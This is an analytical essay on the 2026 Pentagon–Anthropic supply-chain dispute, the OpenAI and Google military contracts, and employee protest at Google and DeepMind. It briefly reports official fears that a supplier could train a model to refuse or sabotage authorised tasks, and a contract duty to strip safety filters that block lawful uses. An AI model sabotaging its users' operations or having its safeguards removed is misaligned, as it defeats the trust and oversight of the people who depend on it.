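The law that Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 give foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified applying the law to Anthropic in a four-page memo for the Pentagon. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it had become hostile through the press, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

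He later explained that last charge by saying that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander has good reason to dislike having to call a supplier during an attack. But the memo's more serious charge, sabotage, had little support. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about new contract wording, "I think we are very close here."

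On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under the statute. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

The dispute continued after the ruling because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer told the judges in May that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that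 distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority opinion, quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks. That fear is compatible with the evidence in California, because although Anthropic cannot alter a model that is already on a military network, it trains the next version and could teach it to refuse. But any AI supplier could do the same, and Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon which uses it opposed, which makes sabotage seem less likely.

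Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) noted that the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 and thought it would probably agree to a rehearing. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in defence work.

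### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, OpenAI published part of the contract and claimed that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also accepted an "any lawful use" term. Google followed in late April, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms, as Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune.

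The OpenAI and Google agreements both allow any lawful use, but they differ in what else they say.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | The tools "will not" be used for surveillance of people in the US, including with purchased data | The model "should not" be used for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | OpenAI lists directing them as a forbidden use | The model "should not" be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
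| Safety filters | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must adjust them if they block a lawful use the government wants |

Unlike "should not", "will not" creates a duty. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's wording describes the parties' intentions without binding the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought that OpenAI, but not Google, had obtained a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

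The rule on filters could matter even more in practice. Suppose an intelligence analyst buys location records from a data broker and asks Gemini to list everyone who attended a demonstration and guess their political views. The purchase may well be lawful. On Bullock's reading, if Gemini refuses, Google must remove the safeguard that caused the refusal. OpenAI's contract does not appear to require this, but Bullock warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might weaken the company's assurances.

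OpenAI's limits also have gaps. Its published weapons clause prohibits the model from independently directing weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. In a passage quoted in the commentary *Perfectly Transparent*, OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. *Perfectly Transparent* expresses uncertainty about whether this would hold.

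OpenAI also relies heavily on technical protection. It says that its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and that it can verify compliance independently because it operates its own classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses). But a model running in a data centre could still pick a target and send the coordinates to a drone. The classifiers could help prevent this, but nobody outside the company can test them. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* makes this complaint and says that readers should not expect any proof. In September, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests.

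### Letters, a court brief and a boycott

Before Anthropic's deadline, more than 60 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Google signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic, according to an early count in the newsletter article *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*. A company is easier to pressure if its competitors have already given in, so a shared refusal would have been more effective than the same number of objections at a single firm. Within a day or so, OpenAI's announcement ended the hope of a shared refusal.

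Employees also took part through the court case. In March, staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in their personal capacities", offering the court their expertise as outsiders to the case. They filed again in April. The signatories, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, worked for Anthropic's competitors but argued that its technical and policy concerns were legitimate.

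The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the protesters' brief and partly because they remembered Maven. They worried that Google might sign a deal and then back out again. Protesters usually try to change their employer's mind, so they may not have expected to influence the customer. The officials' hesitation lasted about six weeks at most, since Google's deal became public at the end of April.

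Dissent achieved more at OpenAI, where employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised publicly for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March OpenAI announced wording added to the deal that explicitly excluded domestic surveillance using purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

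OpenAI presented the new wording as a clarification of principles that both sides already shared, but a contract that needed amending within three days had probably left out something important. It is hard to tell how much employees influenced the change, because the boycott was directly threatening the company's income at the same time. The renegotiation kept the "any lawful use" term but narrowed what the Pentagon could do under it, which is roughly what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance and failed to get.

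When news of the likely deal leaked in April, nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. The total later reached about 1,000, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military. The researcher said that the memo never explicitly acknowledged the agreement and that many colleagues had not heard of either the deal or the letter. The Maven letter had attracted about four times as many signatures from a smaller workforce, but if many employees never saw the new letter, its signature count is a poor measure of their views.

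### One hard-to-replace scientist

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried a different method, which he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. In January, federal agents shot and killed at least two people during immigration operations, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He doubted that sit-ins or a large petition would persuade the company. He reasoned that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers left but might give way if a handful of irreplaceable people were ready to go, and he then decided that one such person might be enough.

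Turner had Dean in mind. Dean had helped build Google's core systems, co-led the Gemini project, and signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act, quietly secured promises of support from several senior colleagues, and wrote a 25-page proposal for Dean to take to Pichai.

The proposal would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. To police these limits, the chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. Google's cloud business, which had the most to lose, would hold two of the body's seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but the company would have to report any such decisions to all its AI employees once a year. He could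 also abolish the body after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found. Turner included some provisions he expected to lose, such as a right to appeal to Alphabet's board, so that negotiators could trade them away.

This design is more practical than a general demand for ethics because it assumes that executives will sometimes overrule their advisers and lets staff see when they do. But it depends on the chief scientist appointing independent people, and all the advisers would still work for Google.

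Google never tested the idea. Dean had lunch with Turner on 17 March and did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would hear nothing for months. Google signed with the Pentagon before the end of April. Turner has since published the proposal in a form that any AI or cloud company could use.

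He admits that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away, and might have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI by doing so earlier. This is only his account, and colleagues may have pressed the same points in private. He mentions one senior person who worked hard to stop the deal. Still, he had found someone with unusual leverage and given that person a detailed plan, and the agreement contained no binding limit on either of the uses he feared.

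### Resignations and a union

Turner left because he felt he could not stay in good conscience. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay in July. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned over the deal and said management had "lost its moral compass". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees had publicly said they resigned because of the agreement.

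Dean left in August to found a start-up with three other senior Google AI researchers. Turner was pleased that Dean was now honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence linked the departure to the Pentagon. Not every exit from DeepMind that summer can be counted as a protest. According to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), insiders blamed low morale on delayed models and the loss of well-known colleagues as well as on a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts".

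Sofia Liguori's objections went further than Turner's. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports her account. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. The day after news of the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and in October she resigned. She believes the technology makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". In a farewell letter, she told colleagues that racing to deploy general-purpose AI agents in present conditions would do more harm than good. Turner's contract terms might have kept him at Google a while longer, but they would not have resolved her objection, which was to the product itself.

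The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 other DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise not to build weapons. In 2026 another union, Prospect, won the right to speak to Google's British staff. Such an access agreement is much weaker than recognition, which obliges an employer to negotiate. Even recognition would not give the union a say over Gemini's customers, because a British union recognised through the statutory procedure can insist on bargaining over only pay, hours and holidays. A union could still protect people who speak up, and Google could agree to discuss other subjects.

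### The case for accepting the term

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected governments should decide how armed forces fight. Hegseth wrote that this was a matter for the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". A supplier's limits on lawful uses can also cause problems if it objects to a new task after a unit has come to depend on its model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military needs.

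Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Thayer agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The democratic argument works well against a supplier that wants to approve operations one at a time, but less well against one that states its limits before signing, because the government can then buy elsewhere. The argument also assumes that legislators have considered the uses in question, but Congress has not decided whether agencies may use AI to assemble profiles of millions of Americans from purchased data. Until it does, an "any lawful use" term leaves the choice to the officials who want the profiles. The public does not clearly side with the Pentagon either, since most Americans in the February poll for ITIF thought technology companies should be allowed to set limits.

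Companies that signed could also use the replaceability argument. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Anthropic lost its place, and Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. But moving military users to a different model takes longer than signing a new supplier, and the Pentagon did not treat Claude as easy to replace. It threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the model, gave itself six months to remove it, and kept negotiating after the designation. News reports in April said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

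Google had a further reason to sign because refusing had become dangerous. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. An executive who thought Anthropic was right could still conclude that Google should not risk the same treatment, particularly when competitors had already accepted the term. That risk could make signing prudent, but it does not show that the term is a good one. It also suggests that the companies' acceptance is poor evidence of what they would have agreed to freely.

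The remaining argument is that companies gain influence by working with the government. OpenAI wrote that the only good path requires "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", and that it wanted the people defending the United States to have the best tools. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. The amendment of 2 March partly supports this argument, because a company without a contract could not have negotiated an amendment.

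Hassabis made a similar case inside Google. According to Turner, he told staff that the company had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and that its principles had not changed, since it would still ask whether benefits substantially outweighed harms. He had once tried to give DeepMind a partly independent governing board, but Pichai refused, and Hassabis came to believe that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He now preferred to have a say in decisions himself. Turner replied that his involvement had not produced a single binding provision in the Pentagon agreement.

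Turner's reply is hard to answer for this contract, although nobody can know whether the terms would have been worse without Hassabis. Internal influence does seem to work sometimes, since Turner also reports that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers can judge a drone contract because they know what the drone is for, but they don't know which uses the military will choose under an agreement that covers every lawful use, so they can't weigh its benefits and harms.

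### What an engineer can find out

An engineer who works on such a model has the same difficulty. The court record in the Anthropic case is unusually clear about what a supplier can see. Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, which test it before use, and after that the company cannot view the prompts. The military version of Claude has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the engineers who built the safeguard cannot learn what it has caught. The usage policy was only a promise by the customer, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the military would make that promise, and a breach of it might never have been discovered.

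Even Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that he does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike on the school in Minab.

Google's managers reassured staff that the military had "only API access", meaning that military computers send requests to the model and receive answers. Ordinary customers' requests go to Google's machines, where the company can scan them for misuse. Turner doubts that a commander would send details of a secret mission to Google. He guesses that the company instead installs servers inside a closed military network, which would make the reassurance true but of little value. He also worries that nobody working on such a network will have the training to read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, a check that AI companies increasingly rely on.

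If OpenAI's arrangement works as the company describes, it should let OpenAI see more of how the Pentagon uses its models, because OpenAI runs the classifiers and keeps some of its own staff "in the loop". Those employees may learn a good deal, but if the work is classified, they cannot lawfully share it with the colleagues who trained the models, so most engineers at OpenAI will know little more than those at Google.

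Engineers know how often their model is wrong, and they can draw conclusions from that without seeing any prompts. In a hypothetical case, an agency searches the records of a million people for 100 who are planning violence. The model finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people, so more than 99% of those it flags are innocent. An engineer who has measured the error rate can warn managers that the model is unfit for this use, as the ACM code would expect, whether or not anyone has tried it yet. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan made a similar judgement about weapons, saying that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone and that his concern was the precedent the contract sets for later ones.

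Engineers who adapt a model for military users will know more than their colleagues about what the customer wants from it, even if they never see it in use. Google's duty to adjust safety filters could reveal some of the military's plans to these engineers, though the company's negotiators may not have intended this. If the military asked Google to stop Gemini from refusing a particular kind of task, the engineer who made the change would learn more about those plans from the request than from anything else in the agreement.

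## What decides whether employee protest changes a contract

Google gave up Project Maven after its employees protested, but it kept Project Nimbus and signed with the Pentagon in 2026 despite similar objections. Microsoft's employees got part of what they wanted. Participants attribute the different results to the job market, the protesters' skills, leaks to the press and other conditions. The cases suggest that protest works best when the company would lose little by leaving the contract.

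### What researchers have counted

Most of the systematic evidence about protest in the technology industry comes from news reports. Collective Action in Tech, an archive started in 2020, lists actions workers took together and excludes individual resignations and leaks. Anway reports in *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* that the archive's compilers found one action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. More than 80% of the decade's actions had taken place since 2019. These totals cover all technology company workers, not only engineers, and the compilers may have missed older protests that left little trace online.

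Tan, Luka and Mazo used the archive in an *ILR Review* article on why American technology professionals had begun to organise. According to *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), the article's main finding is that taking part in social and ethical protest strongly predicts taking part in labour organising. One explanation may be that engineers who object to a contract discover how little say they have, and then organise over pay and conditions too. Google's history fits this explanation, since the Alphabet Workers Union followed the Maven protest and the walkout. But the same outspoken people may simply join both kinds of campaign, which would also explain the finding.

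Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, counted individual acts as well as collective ones. He searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for protests at Google and Microsoft, narrowed 11,859 articles to 154, and found 153 actions in them. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16%. War and the treatment of Palestinians together accounted for 14%, half the share for pay, benefits and employment status. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, which might be because protesters were treated more harshly or because newspapers lost interest. Only about 40% of the actions overlapped with those in the archive, partly because the two projects had different rules about what to include.

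Abdalla asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to compare 37 tactics, because a count of protests cannot show which tactics work. They saw four tactics at a time and picked the most and least effective. A tactic's score is the share of its appearances in which they picked it as most effective, minus the share in which they picked it as least effective, so scores run from −1 to 1. The employees scored the tactics for risk in the same way.

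The activists tended to rate effective tactics as risky too. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.58, where 1 would mean that both put the tactics in the same order. Among forms of protest, they rated strikes and disruptive sit-ins as both the most effective and the most dangerous for the protester. They thought leaks were effective and gave low scores to lawsuits and similar formal routes. They rated resigning in public as much more effective than resigning quietly, and only slightly riskier. Their ratings were highly consistent with one another, but only five people completed the full set of comparisons, and Abdalla did not check the ratings against what companies actually did.

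### Would a radical wing help?

Abdalla argues that the movement needs a more radical wing, with bigger demands and tougher tactics, because managers would then see the moderates as the reasonable people to deal with. One of his examples is the American civil rights movement, where Martin Luther King could warn that people would turn to Malcolm X if peaceful protest failed. He does not rule out sabotage or other violence, which his raters scored highest for both impact and risk.

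The research Abdalla cites is mixed. One study found that radicals increase support for moderates, while another found that violent radicals bring more repression without necessarily harming the cause. He acknowledges that much of this work is about democracies and that workplaces are not democracies.

The disputes at Google and Microsoft give his argument little support. The Maven campaign won with a petition, awkward questions and mocking pictures, and had no radical wing to make it look moderate. Microsoft had already hired a law firm to investigate when protesters occupied its president's office. More than 50 people lost their jobs over the sit-ins at Google, by the organisers' count, and Nimbus did not change. Sabotage of military software would also endanger soldiers and civilians, and support the Pentagon's claim that a supplier with objections is a security risk.

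Sum and colleagues studied organising in more ordinary workplaces. They interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces, mostly about unions, though many also wanted to organise over ethical concerns such as militarism. Layoffs persuaded some people that they needed a union and made others afraid that they would be laid off next. After a round of layoffs at one company, managers offered every employee money to leave. Most accepted, including the remaining organisers, and the union dissolved. Some interviewees had been unemployed for well over a year.

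Another organiser doubted that remote workers would strike alongside colleagues they did not see every day. An engineer advised others that organising depends on skill in one-to-one conversations, which software work does not teach. The researchers interviewed only organisers, so the study provides less evidence about why other employees stay out.

### Four disputes compared

The share of staff who signed a letter gives a rough measure of support. Nearly 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, or 4.7% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees at the time. About 90 Google employees backed the 2021 letter against Nimbus, or 0.06% of Alphabet's roughly 150,000 employees. About 1,000 people signed the 2026 letter, or 0.5% of the company's roughly 190,000 employees.

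| | Project Maven, 2018 | Project Nimbus, since 2021 | Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2024–2026 | Google and the Pentagon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of contract | Custom work for one project | Cloud services for a government | Cloud services on Microsoft's ordinary terms | General-purpose model for any lawful use |
| Value | $15 million expected at first | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Unclear | Unclear |
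| Share of staff who signed | 4.7% | 0.06% of Google's staff | No confirmed count | 0.5% |
| Resignations | About a dozen | A few, and more than 50 dismissals by the organisers' count | Few known, and several dismissals | Several, including a director |
| Outside pressure | Journalists and over 1,000 academics | Journalists, rights groups and shareholders | Journalists, rights groups and investors | Journalists and legal experts |
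| Rival suppliers | Available | Available | Available | Several had already signed |
| Management's response | Staff meetings, then a concession | Dismissals and a defence of the contract | Dismissals and two reviews | A memo defending military work |
| Result | Google did not renew | Contract continues | Microsoft ended some services to one unit | Google signed |

The share of Google's employees who signed the Maven letter was about nine times the share who signed the 2026 one, but many employees apparently never heard of the second letter. The company-wide share may also understate opposition among those who build the models, since about 250 of DeepMind's and Google's research staff signed Alex Turner's petition within a day or two. Even many signatures do not guarantee a response. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google had already ignored a large petition about its work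 for immigration agencies.

### Jobs and scarce skills

In 2018 Google's employees could plausibly threaten to work elsewhere. Their letter, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*, warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan in May 2026 that cost-cutting and layoffs had since weakened employees' influence, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. An anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking workforces made internal protest harder.

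Alphabet still has plenty of potential protesters, with more than twice as many employees as in 2018, but layoffs make them more afraid of losing their jobs. Even in the strong job market of 2018 and 2019, letters from employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce failed to end any contracts. Microsoft made its partial concession in 2025, although it laid off thousands of people that year.

Protesters' scarce skills could matter more than their numbers. Turner's appeal to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, did not really test this, since there is no public evidence that Dean threatened to resign before Google signed. The engineers who delayed Google's classified work in 2018 withheld a scarce skill together, but DeepMind's objectors have left one at a time, so Google could replace each of them separately. One was the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who resigned in October because he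 thought Google's oversight of military AI was inadequate, according to a BBC report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind's London staff will vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. Its organisers want employees to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could help armed forces automate killing. Management says the union can bargain over matters such as holidays and hours, but not over which contracts people work on.

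Steinhorn, whose article favours the union, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it worries so much about losing researchers. Sofia Liguori, who supported the union before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance. Nobody has tested that claim. A right to refuse would let individuals follow their consciences, but it would threaten a contract only if enough specialists refused the same project and Google could not reassign the work. If the contract were for a general-purpose model, they might have to refuse to work on the model itself.

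### The cost of leaving

A contract's size is a poor guide to whether a company will give it up. Google left Maven, which was small at first, but Microsoft kept a contract of similar size with Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2018.

The terms for leaving a contract fit the results better. Google only had to let the Maven contract expire, and Microsoft could cut off a customer that broke its ordinary terms, whereas the Nimbus contract penalises any suspension. Companies don't always leave when they easily can, since Microsoft could presumably have ended some of its American contracts too. But when leaving is hard, managers who agree with the protesters may still decide that the penalty is too high. Employees therefore have the best chance of changing a contract before the company signs it, when they are also least likely to know about it.

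News of Google's 2026 agreement leaked before the company signed, so it could have refused without breaking a contract. But it had just seen the government try to drive Anthropic out of federal work for refusing. In a memo to senior colleagues, Turner predicted that Google would give in, citing its many government contracts, the antitrust pressure it faced, and its earlier compliance when less was at stake. A good job market and a larger petition might not have outweighed these risks.

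### Publicity and internal discussion

All four disputes received press coverage, so publicity alone cannot explain the results. Journalists published internal reports and contract terms from Nimbus for years without changing the contract. The reports about Microsoft, by contrast, gave evidence that a customer had broken the company's own rules. Managers could enforce those rules against one unit without deciding whether to serve the Israeli military at all.

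A much older dispute at Polaroid, the camera company, followed a similar course. In 1970 Black employees learned that South Africa's government was using Polaroid equipment to make the passbooks that enforced apartheid. They demanded that the company leave the country, and they organised a boycott. As Lazare recounts, Polaroid responded in 1971 by requiring its South African distributors to pay non-white workers good salaries. It left in 1977, after the Boston Globe revealed that it was still selling to the government. The employees had made the sales a public issue, but the company's position became too hard to defend only when new evidence appeared seven years later.

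Employees need to talk to each other before they can produce a petition or a leak. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and the internal social network, where opponents of the project had first told colleagues about it. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. She had left Google by the end of the Maven dispute, so she probably learned of the later changes from former colleagues. Openness may have been declining before then. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* lists executives' decreasing transparency among the complaints of people who resigned in 2018.

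Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She said that when she shared news articles about Nimbus in internal channels, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" because its policies prohibited "aggressive language". Other companies have set similar limits. A former Cisco employee told Lazare that in March 2025 the company banned discussion of the Middle East conflict from company-wide forums.

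Managers have some reason for such rules, because people with relatives on opposite sides of a war may have to work together. But removing news about the company's own contracts also stops employees from learning what they are helping to sell. Google told the BBC that staff have channels for raising concerns safely and that it forbids retaliation. Liguori said people still feared for their careers and felt watched.

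Google has not closed every discussion channel. In February 2026 Turner posted a call to support Anthropic in a DeepMind discussion group, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising directly through large channels, so he wrote to those colleagues privately about his petition. Restrictions on discussion therefore help to explain why so few people across Google signed the later letter, but not why the company disregarded hundreds of people who did, including many it would have found hard to replace.

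### Other suppliers

The Pentagon and the Israeli military could turn to other companies in all four disputes, but Google still left Maven and Microsoft still cut off Unit 8200. Having rival suppliers affects whether the customer gets the technology more than whether a particular employer agrees to provide it.

Rivals can still make it easier for managers to reject a protest. In 2018 Google had to defend its own decision to join Maven, but in 2026, as Beatrice Nolan points out, it could reply that it was not the only company to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to ifeng, seven others, including Oracle and SpaceX, signed similar contracts. Google and OpenAI employees had tried to prevent this excuse with their joint letter in February.

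### What four cases cannot settle

The comparison covers six commonly suggested conditions: a tight labour market, scarce skills, a small contract, publicity, open internal discussion and rivals willing to take the work. Even if each is simply present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, and the four disputes cover at most four of those combinations. Between 2018 and 2026, job security at Google also declined, the company restricted discussion and the government became more willing to punish a refusal. Because these changes happened together, Google's history cannot show how much each one mattered.

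These are also unusually well-known disputes. Reporters cover a company that gives up a contract, but they may never hear of a manager who rejects a petition from 30 people. News reports therefore probably make protest look more successful than it is. Abdalla believes that protests have succeeded less often as companies have responded by dismissing employees and agreeing to contract terms that prevent withdrawal. The four disputes fit that view, but he relied mainly on newspaper reports, which would miss most quiet failures and any quiet successes.

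Researchers could make the opposite error, underestimating the effect of protest, if they overlook contracts that a company never seeks. Beatrice Nolan writes that the Maven protest made Google wary of any project for the American defence industry. If an executive decides not to bid because they expect another revolt, there is no petition or resignation for researchers to count. Noam Perry of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, told Lazare that a campaign may fail against its target and still persuade other companies to avoid the controversy. Perry supports boycotts of Israel and has an interest in believing this. The claim is plausible, but researchers could test it only if companies disclosed which contracts they had decided not to bid for and why.

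### The commercial explanation

A sceptic could explain most of these results by arguing that companies give up contracts that have become bad business and let employees believe they won. Maven brought in little money, and Google lacked the security clearances it needed for the much larger JEDI cloud contract. Microsoft risked legal trouble in Europe by storing recordings of Palestinians' calls there.

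The growth of military business also fits the sceptic's account. Lazare cites González's calculation that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with major technology companies from 2019 to 2022 were worth more than $62 billion. Venture capital firms invested a further $100 billion in military technology start-ups from 2021 to 2023. Google dropped its promise not to build weapons in 2025, when military work was worth much more than in 2018.

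There is less evidence that companies falsely credit employees. Google's cloud chief attributed the Maven decision to the backlash, but she said so at an internal meeting, and Microsoft publicly thanked The Guardian instead of the protesters. Executives have a reason to play down employees' influence, because admitting that a protest worked could encourage more protests.

The commercial explanation also leaves out how protest can change what is good business. Maven became a liability largely because employees had objected to it, talked to journalists and threatened the company's reputation with future recruits. The employees had created the commercial reason to leave. They could not do the same in 2026. Several hundred signatures and a few resignations made signing the agreement only slightly less attractive, while refusing could have lost Google government business far beyond the agreement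 itself.
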